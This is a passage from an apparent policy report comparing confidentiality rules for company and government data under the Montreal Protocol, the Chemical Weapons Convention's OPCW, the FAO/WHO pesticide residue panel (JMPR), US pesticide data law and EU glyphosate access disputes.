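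These rules mainly protect the panel from conflicts of interest. They matter because many people who understand the chemicals have worked for companies that sell them. In 2004 the committee had already disqualified a few members from reviewing nominations in which they were too closely involved.

But the terms contain no procedure for a company or government to submit confidential data. The Stockholm code, despite its faults, specifies how to label a document, who will read it and what happens to it afterwards. A government that wanted to show the ozone panel a confidential stock figure would have to work this out for itself, with no assurance that the figure would stay out of the panel's report, which goes to every party.

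### Publishing totals instead of company figures

The eventual solution was to publish only the sum of the companies' figures. From 2007, EPA released the national inventory each year without first notifying the companies, and kept each company's holding confidential.

A combined total conceals each company's stocks only if it covers enough companies. If two companies hold a total of 5,000 tonnes, the one with 3,000 can work out that the other has 2,000. The producers' association accepted the policy but reserved the right to object if the number of competitors fell to two or fewer. EPA agreed to reconsider if the number dropped appreciably.

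Other published figures can also reveal a company's confidential data. EPA let companies sell old stock to critical users in proportion to their holdings, so anyone who knew the national inventory could have calculated a company's stock from its sales allowance. EPA therefore named the 22 companies with allowances for 2008 but published only the combined amount. It did publish each company's allowance for new production, which was based on 1991 market shares and did not reveal current stocks.

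Publishing the total let outsiders check EPA's work. For 2008, EPA started with the stock at the beginning of 2007, subtracted expected use that year and a reserve, and counted the rest as available. The producers' association checked the calculation and found a 91-kilogram error, which EPA corrected.

But outsiders could not check the company reports behind the total. In the same rule, EPA estimated how much newly made gas had gone unsold in 2006 by subtracting reported sales from supply. The producers' association objected that about 20 suppliers had not reported their sales, and that these accounted for some 80% of the supposed surplus. The association would not name the suppliers, so EPA could not confirm the claim and kept its method. EPA also gave two figures for the stock at the end of 2006, 7,671 tonnes in its 2007 rule and 7,941 tonnes in its later table, and a reader cannot tell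 which companies account for the difference.

The technology panel also works with totals. According to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), the world produced 8,935 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024 for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the ban does not cover. The panel expects supplies of halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas used to fight fires, to run out around 2035, give or take four years. It combined data from civil aviation, the oil and gas industry and nuclear power plants with the amounts recovered from scrapped ships, and a reader can use the resulting estimate without knowing what any one company holds.

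The panel can check its figures for these gases without relying on companies, because scientists can measure concentrations in the atmosphere and estimate emissions from them. Its halon estimates agree well with such measurements, but its methyl bromide figures are less certain. Although the last request for a critical-use exemption came in 2025, research published in China points to emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year whose source nobody has identified.

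## The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex

Under the Montreal Protocol, the US government could keep its methyl bromide total from the other parties by treating it as confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow this for data that states need to check on each other. Each government must let the others see what it declares, though it may withhold a great deal from the public.

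The convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces it, and OPCW (2018) counted 193 parties. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors and works under a Director-General. The Conference of the States Parties makes the main decisions, and a 41-member Executive Council oversees day-to-day business.

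A state that had destroyed its chemical weapons could use its ordinary chemical industry to rebuild them, so negotiators agreed that inspectors would also visit some commercial plants. An inspector may learn how a company runs a process, what the process costs and who buys the product. Unlike a company dealing with the Stockholm committee, the plant's owner cannot refuse the terms, because its government has already promised to admit inspectors. Companies and defence ministries therefore had good reason to want the protection of confidential information settled in the treaty itself.

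The basic rules are in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. OPCW (2017), the latest revision of the organisation's policy on confidentiality, fills in the details over nearly 70 pages. The conference adopted the policy by decision and can amend it without asking states to ratify the change.

### Limits on what inspectors collect

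The annex begins by limiting what the OPCW collects, since the organisation cannot leak information it does not have. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time and efficiently, and it must specify that information as precisely as possible. Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires, and they may not record anything they happen to learn that is unrelated to compliance.

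Before an inspection, an agreement for the particular plant sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take samples and where confidential papers will stay. During the visit, the government can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection, and the inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them.

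The OPCW policy defines information broadly enough to include chemicals carried by dust or filters, and it warns that inspectors' clothes and belongings can also become sources of information. Precautions include changing clothes, leaving personal items outside and giving equipment extra cleaning. Equipment can also be sent to The Hague under joint seal for decontamination, with a representative of the inspected state watching. If nothing else works, the equipment stays at the plant. Governments may not use these precautions to delay an inspection.

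The most sensitive papers often stay at the plant as well. If inspectors need a plan or photograph only to inspect one site, the site may keep it locked up there. The policy applies this to process flow diagrams and to lists of customers with the quantities each one bought. Inspectors read these documents on site and give them the highest level of protection, but the documents never enter the OPCW's files. Unlike papers submitted under the Stockholm code, they remain available to later inspection teams. But nobody in The Hague or in another government can recheck the first team's interpretation of them.

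The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The company and its government may well disagree with the inspectors about what is relevant, and the policy lets the inspectors decide. They must consult the government fully, but if they still maintain that a fact is relevant to their mandate, the government may not object to including it in the preliminary findings. However, inspectors may not take away information that the government considers confidential unless the government has received a copy or consented.

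Where necessary, the secretariat rewrites information in an inspection report in a less sensitive form before giving it to anyone other than the inspected state. Other parties may therefore see less of the inspection's results than the inspected state does.

### Who designates information, and at what level

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, information is confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. Companies cannot make this designation. No official has to agree to it, whereas under the Stockholm code an official must.

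The Director-General can also treat information as confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the convention. The Director-General must weigh the needs of verification and the benefits of telling people how the convention is working against the possible harm, including harm to a company, and the chance that someone would gain a selective advantage. A state may weigh the same factors before designating information as confidential, but it does not have to.

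Confidential information then receives one of three classifications.

| Level | What a leak could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudice the interests of a state, company or citizen, or the convention's effectiveness or credibility | Routine confidential correspondence between a government and the secretariat |
| OPCW Protected | Cause substantial damage to them | Unpublished technical information about a production process |
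| OPCW Highly Protected | Cause serious damage to them, for instance to national security or commercial secrecy | A detailed list of a plant's customers and the quantities sold to each |

The three levels differ only in degree, and the policy's examples overlap. A state's annual declaration is an example at all three, because each state decides how sensitive its declaration is. The state can specify how long the classification should last. If it does not, the classification has no end date, and the OPCW cannot lower or remove it without the state's written consent. The Director-General may ask for that consent from time to time. A cautious official has little reason to give consent or to choose a low level, so some overclassification seems likely.

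Companies depend on their governments throughout. The criteria take a company's losses into account, but the company cannot classify a document itself or authorise the OPCW to release one, because release requires the state's consent.

In the United States, companies file their declarations with the Department of Commerce. Under the department's Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations, the government passes confidential business information to the OPCW and other parties in line with the annex. Its policy is to designate facility information in declarations as "protected", the middle classification level, and confidential business information that inspectors receive on site as "protected" or "highly protected", depending on its sensitivity. American law also exempts such information from ordinary freedom-of-information requests.

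### Access inside the organisation

A document's classification determines how people must store, send and track it. Access depends instead on whether a person needs the information for their work. Rank alone does not entitle anyone to read a document, not even members of the organisation's governing bodies.

Each job description in the secretariat states what confidential information the post requires. The OPCW records every time a staff member opens confidential material, and for material at the highest classification level it must define the person's access in writing, case by case. It must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Outsiders, including laboratories that analyse samples, need authorisation from the Director-General or a senior delegate and must be covered by a specific secrecy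 agreement.

Staff members sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. OPCW (2015) traces the requirement to both the annex and the staff rules. The annex separately prohibits staff from disclosing confidential information after they leave, with no time limit, which matters because a manufacturing process may stay valuable for decades. When the agreement expires, the OPCW can no longer rely on it in court, but the former employee's obligation under the treaty continues.

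### What every party receives

The need-to-know rule could easily have become a reason for keeping governments in the dark about each other. To prevent this, the OPCW annex requires the secretariat to supply all parties routinely with the data they need to be assured that the others are still complying. These data include:

- the initial and annual declarations that states make about chemical weapons, the facilities that produced them and the relevant parts of civilian industry;
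- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification;
- any other information that the convention requires OPCW to give to all parties.

The OPCW policy describes the parties' need to know this information as "primary and unconditional". It repeats under each of the three classifications that the information must be sent to them, and the secretariat has to send it without seeking further internal approval. Other governments therefore still receive a declaration that a state has marked "highly protected", but they must store it as carefully as the marking requires.

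Governments that receive the data must protect it according to its classification and may use it only for purposes connected with the convention. If asked, a government must explain how it handles the data and name the people who have received it.

This is almost the reverse of the Stockholm arrangement. If the Montreal Protocol had contained such a rule, and had included national stocks in the data to be shared, the United States could have classified its methyl bromide total but would still have had to send it to every party.

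The sharing rule creates a commercial risk for companies, because their information goes to nearly 200 governments, some of which may own or favour a competitor. The limits on collection help to reduce that risk. States can accept wide sharing more easily when the declarations contain little beyond what verification needs. A treaty that copied the sharing rule without the limits would probably meet much more resistance from industry.

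The rule does not cover some important information. The parties are entitled to general reports on verification, but the list does not mention reports on individual inspections. If a government wants confidential details for a more specific purpose, such as clarifying a suspicion about another state, the Director-General or a senior delegate normally has to confirm the need. The state that supplied the information or to which it refers, which may be the state under suspicion, normally has to agree too.

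The public receives far less information than governments do. The OPCW may publish general information that does not refer to any particular state, most facts about its own organisation, and unclassified information about a state if that state agrees. A declassified document still needs separate approval before release. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, announced that even unclassified material would now carry the label "OPCW OFFICIAL". Governments can therefore check each other's declarations, but independent scientists generally cannot. This may be tolerable when the question is whether a state has kept a promise to other states, but it would be harder to defend for a study of a pesticide's health effects, because people outside government are exposed to the risk.

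### Secrecy as a cover for violations

An inspected state might also try to use confidentiality to hide forbidden work, for example by describing a suspicious building as commercially sensitive. Under the OPCW policy, a confidentiality designation may not weaken a state's obligation to demonstrate compliance, and it "shall not be used by a State Party to conceal non-compliance". A state also may not withhold consent to the release of documents to escape its obligations.

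The prohibition on concealment appears in the policy, not in the annex. On inspections, the annex allows states to take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that they meet their obligations to demonstrate compliance. A government that denies inspectors access to an area for good commercial reasons must still find another way to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

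The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a duty to demonstrate compliance, so a state that refuses access and offers no other evidence has not met that duty. With PFOS, by contrast, missing data tended to favour continued use. Without the duty to demonstrate compliance, a rule against misusing confidentiality would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to prove what a secret document contained.

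The rule against using confidentiality to conceal a violation is difficult to enforce. OPCW's confidentiality policy has no procedure for testing whether a designation does this, and the Director-General cannot remove a classification that a state has chosen. Another party has to pursue the matter, for example by seeking clarification or requesting a challenge inspection, which OPCW carries out in one party at the request of another.

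A state that requests a challenge inspection can send an observer if the inspected state agrees to grant access. The observer may see some confidential information, and the requesting state is then responsible for keeping it secret.

### Leaks and liability

The policy counts any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information as a breach, regardless of intent or harm. Carelessness that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation, even if no disclosure follows.

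The Director-General must investigate when enough facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules, and whenever a state alleges a breach. A company has no right to an investigation and would need to persuade its government to make the allegation. The investigation begins with a preliminary review of the evidence. If there is a case to answer and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General notifies the Executive Council. A staff member under suspicion may lose access to information or be suspended during the inquiry.

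The people and states directly involved receive the full final report, and any other party can ask for a version without the confidential material. The Director-General also summarises the case in an annual report to the conference. The annual report must estimate how many confidential items the secretariat received, produced, stored and passed on, state how many people it cleared to see them, and include any reported losses and alleged breaches. The parties can use these figures, which contain no company's secrets, to judge how much secrecy the system involves.

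Staff who break the confidentiality rules face disciplinary action. For former staff, the penalties are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of financial entitlements such as those from its provident fund. If a serious breach has caused damage, the Director-General can also waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

Under the annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by members of its secretariat. If an inspector sold a company's production process to a rival, the company could not recover its loss from the OPCW. It might be able to sue the inspector if the Director-General waived the inspector's immunity, but few individuals could pay for the loss of an industrial process. The policy leaves compensation to each state's own arrangements.

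A company therefore bears a risk from an inspection it could not refuse. However, member states fund OPCW, and without its immunity from liability, a single large claim could take money away from inspections. Fear of claims might also make inspectors reluctant to look closely. A fairer arrangement might keep the immunity and have governments promise to compensate their own companies, since the governments agreed to the inspections.

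### The Confidentiality Commission

If a breach leads to a dispute between a state and OPCW, the case goes to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. The commission first met in September 1997, according to OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). The conference appoints its 20 members, four from each of five regional groups, for two years in a personal capacity. They may hold no other office in OPCW. The Permanent Court of Arbitration acts as the registry under a 1998 agreement. OPCW would be a party to many of these disputes, and its deputy head, Melono, called an independent registry integral to the commission's impartiality.

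The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) allow the Director-General or a state to bring a case to the commission. The conference can refer other disputes about confidentiality, and two states can choose the commission to settle a disagreement between them. Companies cannot bring cases. Hearings are private, and the members sign their own secrecy agreements.

The commission first tries to get the two sides to agree. Its chair must offer mediation within 21 days of the respondent's written defence. If the case goes to fact-finding or conciliation instead, the commission's final report states whether a breach occurred, who was responsible and how much damage it caused, and recommends a remedy, which is not binding. Two states in dispute can agree to binding arbitration, but the policy does not provide for it in disputes between a state and the OPCW.

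As of May 2016, the Confidentiality Commission had "yet to be called upon" to hear a case since its creation in 1997 (OPCW 2016). Later statements give no sign that this has changed. The members ran a simulated exercise in 2018, and in 2024 they rehearsed conciliation and arbitration with a mock case, while Melono spoke of disputes "that may arise". OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) only updated references to renumbered rules.

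OPCW may have had leaks even though no case has reached the commission. A dispute between a state and OPCW normally gets there only if someone notices a leak, a government complains and the Director-General's investigation fails to settle the matter. A company whose process turned up at a competitor might never learn that an inspection was the source. The breaches recorded in the Director-General's annual reports would be better evidence, although they too include only leaks that somebody detected or suspected. Without any cases, companies have never been able to see how the commission would treat a serious loss.

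### The Scientific Advisory Board

Most of these rules exist because of inspections. A separate body, the Scientific Advisory Board, serves as the convention's technical panel. It advises on scientific change and has no power to enter a plant or demand a document.

France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, arguing that new technology could undermine verification. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the treaty's drafters deliberately left its wording vague because they disagreed about how to divide responsibilities between the Director-General and the states. The commission that prepared for the treaty's entry into force spent four years without agreeing on the scientific board's terms of reference, which the parties adopted in December 1997.

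Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the board has 25 members. The Director-General appoints them for three-year terms from candidates nominated by states, and they serve as independent experts. They come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies, and defence and military organisations. The board reports to the Director-General on scientific developments. It can also advise on changes that states propose to the Annex on Chemicals, which lists the chemicals subject to special controls.

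The board's rules of procedure deal with confidential information by applying the inspection system to its members:

- The board meets in closed session, and observers need the Director-General's written approval.
- Members must comply with the Confidentiality Annex and the policy, and must follow OPCW's confidentiality manual when they use classified documents.
- Each member signs a secrecy agreement with the Director-General.
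- When the board considers confidential information, only specially cleared staff may support the meeting.

The Director-General can dismiss a member for a breach of confidentiality.

Unlike inspectors, who work for the OPCW, a board member may have a job at a chemical company and could read information that would be useful there. The rules require members to disclose any activity that could affect, or appear to affect, their impartiality. The Director-General tells the other members and can ask the member to stop the activity or withdraw from the board's work. This is stricter than the ozone panel's rule, but a member who discloses a conflict still has any knowledge already acquired.

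The rules do not explain how a company could give the board a confidential study. Under the annex, only a state can designate information as confidential. The Director-General could still protect the study at their own discretion, but the test is whether disclosure would damage a state or the convention's mechanisms. Harm to the company is only one factor. A cautious company would probably submit the study through its government.

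The rule of routine provision probably does not cover such a study either. It guarantees that parties see declarations, general verification reports and other information that the treaty requires OPCW to send them, and a company's study supporting the board's advice to list a chemical is not obviously any of these. Board members try to reach consensus, and their report records minority views if they fail, so the parties can learn that the experts disagreed. But the parties have no automatic right to see the disputed evidence, which puts them in much the same position as parties to the Stockholm Convention.

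The board has published work on subjects from chemical forensics to artificial intelligence, on which a working group reported in March 2026. But for some subjects, a few governments may hold most of the relevant knowledge. OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*, a list of the board's documents, includes the Director-General's request to the parties on 2 May 2018 for information on new types of nerve agents. The request suggests that the declarations had not given the organisation all the information it wanted. Routine provision could not supply the rest, because it applies only to information that states have already supplied or that OPCW has produced.

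## The FAO/WHO pesticide panel and unpublished company studies

The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) is a panel of experts convened by two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). It estimates how much of a pesticide people can safely eat and how much may remain on food, and it advises the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body that sets international food standards. JMPR works mainly from unpublished studies that belong to pesticide manufacturers, so it has much more experience with company data than the Stockholm committee or OPCW's scientific board. The committee has seldom had to apply its confidentiality code, and the board has no clear procedure for receiving a company's study.

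WHO calls JMPR an "expert ad hoc body". No treaty created it, so it is not strictly a treaty body. Codex standards do not bind governments by themselves. According to Nemajovsky, Codex members in 1989 only had to make a good-faith effort to adopt the pesticide limits. The limits gained legal weight in 1995, when a WTO agreement on food safety took effect. A national measure that conforms to a Codex standard is now presumed lawful under WTO rules, and a country that wants a stricter limit generally needs a scientific justification.

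In practice JMPR works much like a treaty's technical panel. Experts assess the evidence, governments decide how to act on it, and most of the evidence comes from companies that want to sell the pesticide. JMPR's predecessors set the first acceptable intakes in 1963, before any of the treaties discussed so far existed.

### From a company's studies to a food standard

A review starts when a Codex member or observer nominates a pesticide. The Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues, whose members are governments, puts it on the schedule. Two groups of experts then share the work, according to FAO's *Submission and evaluation of pesticide residues data* (2016).

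WHO's group reads the toxicity studies to find the highest dose that did no harm. It uses that dose to derive an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. Suppose the highest harmless dose in a two-year rat study was 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. With the usual safety factor of 100, the acceptable intake is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.6 milligrams a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms.

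FAO's group reviews field trials, in which researchers treat a crop as the product's label allows and measure the residue left on it. The group proposes a maximum residue level for each crop, and JMPR checks whether the residues in people's diets would stay below the acceptable intake. The committee of governments can accept or reject the proposal. If it accepts, the Codex commission can adopt the limit as an international standard.

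JMPR expects a company that supports its product to send every relevant study, and JMPR itself decides which studies are relevant. It cannot compel anyone to send data, but it can refuse to propose a limit and can list the missing data in its public report.

### The 1983 agreement with the industry

The 1983 agreement that reassured pesticide makers was between their international federation, GIFAP, and the International Programme on Chemical Safety, which handled the toxicity data at WHO. The agreement took the form of a WHO policy statement, and its title covers only data for toxicological evaluation, not the residue trials that go to FAO. Nemajovsky went through its terms:

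- Companies supply all the data that a full evaluation needs and mark the highly confidential parts, which JMPR keeps out of its reports.
- The advisers who review the data serve as individual scientists, not as representatives of a government or institution.
- Advisers agree in writing not to copy the data, share them or use them for anything else, and they return them when they finish.
- At the meeting, only JMPR's experts and the advisers who reviewed the data may use them.
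- Once JMPR has finished with the data, the secretariat asks the company whether it wants them back or wants them destroyed.

During the meeting, each company could also send a representative to meet the chairman privately. (Nemajovsky calls this person the chairman of WHO, but probably means the chair of WHO's experts.) The representative answered questions about the studies and, if necessary, described secret manufacturing methods orally. The chairman could not discuss what he learned with anyone else. A company could send very sensitive papers directly to the chairman, who would describe them to the experts only in general terms and then destroy them.

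This kept trade secrets out of the file, but it left one person to judge whether they mattered. For example, a manufacturing process can leave a toxic impurity in the product. If only the chairman knew the process, his colleagues could not check his opinion that the impurity was harmless. The Stockholm code's arrangement is better because every member who has signed the declaration can read the confidential papers.

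An adviser who misused data could lose their place on JMPR permanently, but the agreement set no civil or criminal penalty. Nemajovsky thought this too weak, and noted that nothing prevented an adviser from having ties to industry or a government.

The agreement was vague about requests from outsiders. If someone asked for an unpublished study, or asked a question that JMPR could answer only by referring to one, the secretariat had to discuss the request with the company. It did not need the company's permission, which is why Nemajovsky wanted the industry to demand a right of consent. Codex had previously given genuine scientists copies of the unpublished reports on request, but in 1975 it excluded confidential information. European courts have since ruled on similar requests, including requests for studies of the weedkiller glyphosate.

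### The terms today

FAO/WHO's *List of Substances Scheduled for New Compounds, Periodic Reevaluation, Follow Up Evaluation* (2023) contains the terms for JMPR's 2024 meeting. The agencies asked for detailed reports of laboratory studies, including data on individual animals. They promised to safeguard unpublished confidential studies and to use them only for JMPR's evaluation. Other FAO/WHO panels may use a study only if the submitter explicitly agrees. In June 2026 the agencies repeated this promise word for word in FAO/WHO's *Food Contaminants*, a call for data for JMPR's sister panel on food additives.

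The main change since 1983 is that the agencies may now keep key material for up to five years, which leaves time to answer a challenge to the result. The old agreement let the secretariat keep data only until JMPR had finished with them. The agencies still return or destroy the other files after an evaluation. When JMPR reviews a pesticide again, FAO asks for the original reports even if the company has supplied them before.

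Companies now also submit their data electronically. They upload toxicity studies to a WHO folder, but they send residue data directly to the FAO expert who will review the pesticide, with a copy to FAO. The security of the residue data therefore depends partly on that expert's computer, whereas the Stockholm secretariat keeps confidential papers locked away.

The 2023 call does not cite the 1983 agreement, and it contains no penalty for leaks or procedure for requests from outsiders. The remaining guidance is fairly old. WHO's website still lists *Pesticide residues in food* (2015), its guide for the experts who review toxicity data, beside the report of JMPR's 2025 meeting.

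Ideas about access have changed more at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, than at JMPR. In July 1983 the OECD adopted a recommendation on protecting companies' rights to data on new chemicals. The current recommendation aims to balance those rights against public access to safety data, and the OECD's *Best Practice Guide for Access and Protection of Proprietary Rights* collects examples of how governments and companies do both. JMPR's call for data offers the public only summaries.

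### What the data are worth under US law

JMPR's summary of a study could help a competitor get a product approved, even if nobody leaks the study itself. American law shows how much money is at stake.

In the early decades of US pesticide regulation, the Department of Agriculture seems to have routinely used one company's test data to assess another's application. Congress restricted this in 1972, and in 1978 it set different rules for data of different ages. The table gives those rules as they stood in 1989.

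| Data | What a later applicant needed |
|---|---|
| Submitted before 1970 | Nothing |
| Submitted from 1970 to September 1978 | The owner's permission or an offer to pay, for 15 years after submission |
| Supporting a new pesticide or use registered after September 1978 | The owner's permission for 10 years after registration, then an offer to pay for 5 more |

If the two companies could not agree on a price, they had to accept binding arbitration. In a dispute over Du Pont's data, the later applicants offered $127,315, a share of what the tests had cost. In December 1988, the arbitrators tied the payment to market share instead. Du Pont's lawyer expected at least $1.5 million.

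In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto's challenge to the 1978 law, the Supreme Court held that test data can be property if state law treats them as trade secrets. The government may therefore owe compensation if it publishes the data or uses them to approve a rival's product, depending on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted them. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed that the government would keep trade secrets confidential, so companies could claim compensation for data submitted in those years if arbitration did not cover their loss. They had no such claim for earlier data, because the government had not guaranteed confidentiality, or for later data, because they had submitted them knowing that the government might disclose or use them.

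Nemajovsky's footnote on the case describes uncompensated use as simply constitutional but leaves out the data from 1972 to 1978. The ruling does not bind an international panel, but the Court's reasoning suggests that a panel should settle its disclosure rules before it collects data, since a company has a much stronger complaint if the rules change afterwards.

Foreign regulators also need not respect exclusive use under US law. Congress therefore barred EPA from knowingly giving companies' data to foreign or multinational pesticide makers without consent. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they will not pass them to such a firm. JMPR cannot ask its readers for a similar promise, because it publishes its summaries worldwide.

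### The notice to national regulators

JMPR prints a notice in its reports instead. The text appears in FAO's *Use of JMPR reports and evaluations by registration authorities*. Because most evaluations rely on unpublished company data, a national authority "should not grant a registration on the basis of an evaluation" unless one of these conditions applies:

- the owner of the data has authorised the authority to use the evaluation in this way;
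- the authority has received the underlying data from the owner;
- it has received them from someone who has the owner's permission.

JMPR was already giving similar advice in its 1979 report. FAO/WHO's report on the 2024 meeting, *Pesticide residues in food* (2025), also lists the notice in its contents.

JMPR has no power over national regulators, so the notice is only a request. In 1989 Nemajovsky wanted the industry to seek an agreement under which governments would cancel registrations that relied on JMPR data without permission. Article 39 of TRIPS may not help a company much here. Its paragraph on test data protects what a government requires from an applicant, but the company gave these data to an international panel.

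If governments follow the notice, it can protect companies for longer than US law does. In the US, a competitor can rely on old data without paying once the statutory period ends, but the notice has no end date. Taken literally, it would stop a government from using JMPR's evaluation to approve a cheap copy of a forty-year-old pesticide. An expiry date would fix this without revealing any study.

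The notice restricts only approvals, which protects companies against free-riding competitors. A government can still ban a pesticide because of what it reads in an evaluation, and it can still adopt the residue limits that JMPR recommends.

### What a reader can check

JMPR publishes its conclusions in a report and gives more detail in separate monographs on toxicity and residues. The report on the 2025 meeting, FAO/WHO's *Pesticide residues in food*, covers 38 pesticides in 962 pages. The monographs can take much longer to appear. The latest toxicity monographs on the WHO page that lists this report are from the September 2023 meeting.

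A reader of a toxicity monograph can see which studies the experts relied on and repeat the arithmetic, such as dividing 1 milligram by 100 in the earlier example. But the reader cannot tell whether 1 milligram did the rats no harm. To find out, a toxicologist would need the records of individual animals, including which ones developed tumours and how a pathologist classified the tumours. If the highest harmless dose was actually 0.3 milligrams, the acceptable intake should be 30% of the published figure.

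Residue limits are easier to check. FAO's monographs summarise all the information behind each limit, and its manual comes with the spreadsheet for calculating limits from trial results. A reader can therefore test whether a limit fits the reported results, but not whether the laboratory measured them correctly.

The company may also have written part of a monograph. According to the disclaimer in FAO/WHO's report on the 2024 meeting, experts may reuse text and tables from the company's dossier if they match the original study, but may not adopt the company's conclusions. Reusing an accurate table saves time, which JMPR is short of. The Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues' *Enhancement of work between CCPR and JMPR* (2024) describes efforts to reduce a backlog of evaluations and increase the panel's capacity. But the company chose what to put in a reused table, and a reader who has only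 the monograph cannot see what it left out.

JMPR's experts can compare a company's dossier with the studies it sends them, but not with studies it never sent, such as the abamectin studies that European regulators did not receive.

Governments can question a result only by submitting a "concern form" with supporting data through the Codex committee, after which JMPR may look at the issue again. A government with its own copy of the company's dossier is much better placed to raise a concern than one that has read only the monograph.

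### Why a company could not simply withdraw

A company that dislikes how a national registration is going can usually withdraw its application without prejudice. But JMPR could continue with data from other sources after the company asked to withdraw, and its report could hurt sales even if it found no danger. Nemajovsky's example is a country that delays a registration because it wants a passage in the report clarified.

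Missing data also tend to count against the product. If the gaps are small and the experts see no short-term danger, JMPR can set a temporary acceptable intake while it waits for more studies. Otherwise it may make cautious assumptions or recommend no limit. In a periodic review of an older pesticide, it may withdraw limits it had recommended. Exporters of treated crops would then depend on each importing country's rules.

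With PFOS, missing data tended to favour continued use. JMPR, by contrast, needs evidence before it recommends a limit, so companies that want a limit have a reason to supply their studies. This incentive probably brings in more data than any promise of secrecy, although companies also wanted that promise.

A manufacturer has little reason to submit its original studies once it loses interest in a product. It may have replaced an old pesticide with a more profitable one, while farmers still buy cheap versions from other firms. If it doesn't submit the studies, those farmers are harmed by the missing data.

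### What a poorer country gains and lacks

Countries with few toxicologists benefit greatly from JMPR because it gives them acceptable intakes and residue limits without their own specialists having to read a large dossier for every pesticide. Common limits also make it easier for their farmers to export food. Nemajovsky wrote that many countries based their pesticide registrations on JMPR's evaluations.

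However, JMPR does not give the studies to any government, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention every party receives the declarations it needs to check on the others. When a manufacturer applies to sell the pesticide in a country, the regulator there can ask for a dossier. Under the voluntary FAO/WHO *International Code of Conduct on Pesticide Management*, companies should make sound data available to governments for this purpose. But a firm that wants to sell a cheap copy may have no dossier, and according to the notice, the regulator should not use JMPR's evaluation instead.

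The difficulty is greatest with pesticides that companies no longer support. According to FAO, a country that wants JMPR to review one must explain why, describe how its farmers use the product and specify the active substance. It must also provide the available data, assessments by other authorities and a recent literature search. JMPR needs enough field trials to set a limit, and published studies rarely include raw data. A poor country whose farmers depend on an old pesticide may be unable to assemble all this, even though the original manufacturer may still have much of it.

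The Codex committee has a procedure for unsupported pesticides that raise no public health concern. It asked a working group to clarify the procedure and report to its 2026 session (Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues, 2025).

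## Court disputes over access to pesticide dossiers in the European Union

Scientists who doubt one of JMPR's conclusions have no right to see the company studies behind it, but in the European Union they can request such studies from a public authority and go to court if it refuses. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews companies' dossiers before the European Commission, the EU's executive, renews or refuses approval of a pesticide's active substance. From 2010, environmental groups, members of the European Parliament and a consultant asked for parts of these files, mostly on the weedkiller glyphosate. Their lawsuits opened many safety studies to the public. In 2019 EU legislators required EFSA to publish studies without waiting for a request.

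Two courts decided the cases. The General Court hears complaints against EU bodies, and the Court of Justice hears appeals and answers questions from national courts.

### The emissions rule

The EU's general law on access to documents requires an institution to refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. Officials therefore weigh the two interests in each case.

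The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on access to information, public participation and access to justice in environmental matters, gives the public a stronger right to environmental information. It lets authorities protect commercial secrets, but not information on emissions. The EU put this rule into two laws. One of them, Regulation 1367/2006, applies to EU bodies such as the Commission and EFSA. If the requested information "relates to emissions into the environment", the regulation presumes an overriding public interest in disclosure, and officials may not weigh that interest against commercial interests.

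Directive 2003/4 applies a similar rule to national authorities, but the law firm Covington pointed out a difference in *CJEU adopts broad interpretation of emissions information that authorities must disclose* (2016). Member states may still refuse to disclose emissions information to protect intellectual property, such as copyright, but not to protect commercial confidentiality, while EU bodies may not refuse on either ground.

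How much of a pesticide dossier can stay confidential then depends almost entirely on what counts as information about emissions. The rule barely affects pesticides if it covers only releases from chimneys and waste pipes, but it leaves nothing in the dossier confidential if it covers anything connected with a substance that ends up outdoors.

### Composition data and bee studies

In 2010 Stichting Greenpeace Nederland and Pesticide Action Network Europe asked the Commission for documents on glyphosate's first EU approval. The Commission released them except for part of a draft assessment report that Germany had written. That part covered the substance's detailed composition, manufacturing process and impurities, and the make-up of finished products. The Commission argued that disclosure would harm the companies' intellectual property. Von Holleben's *Judgment of the General Court of the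 EU on Access to Information* reports that it also argued that the parts already released showed the possible effects of glyphosate emissions, including those of the relevant impurities. In 2013 the General Court ruled for the two groups because it considered that the withheld information related to emissions "in a sufficiently direct manner".

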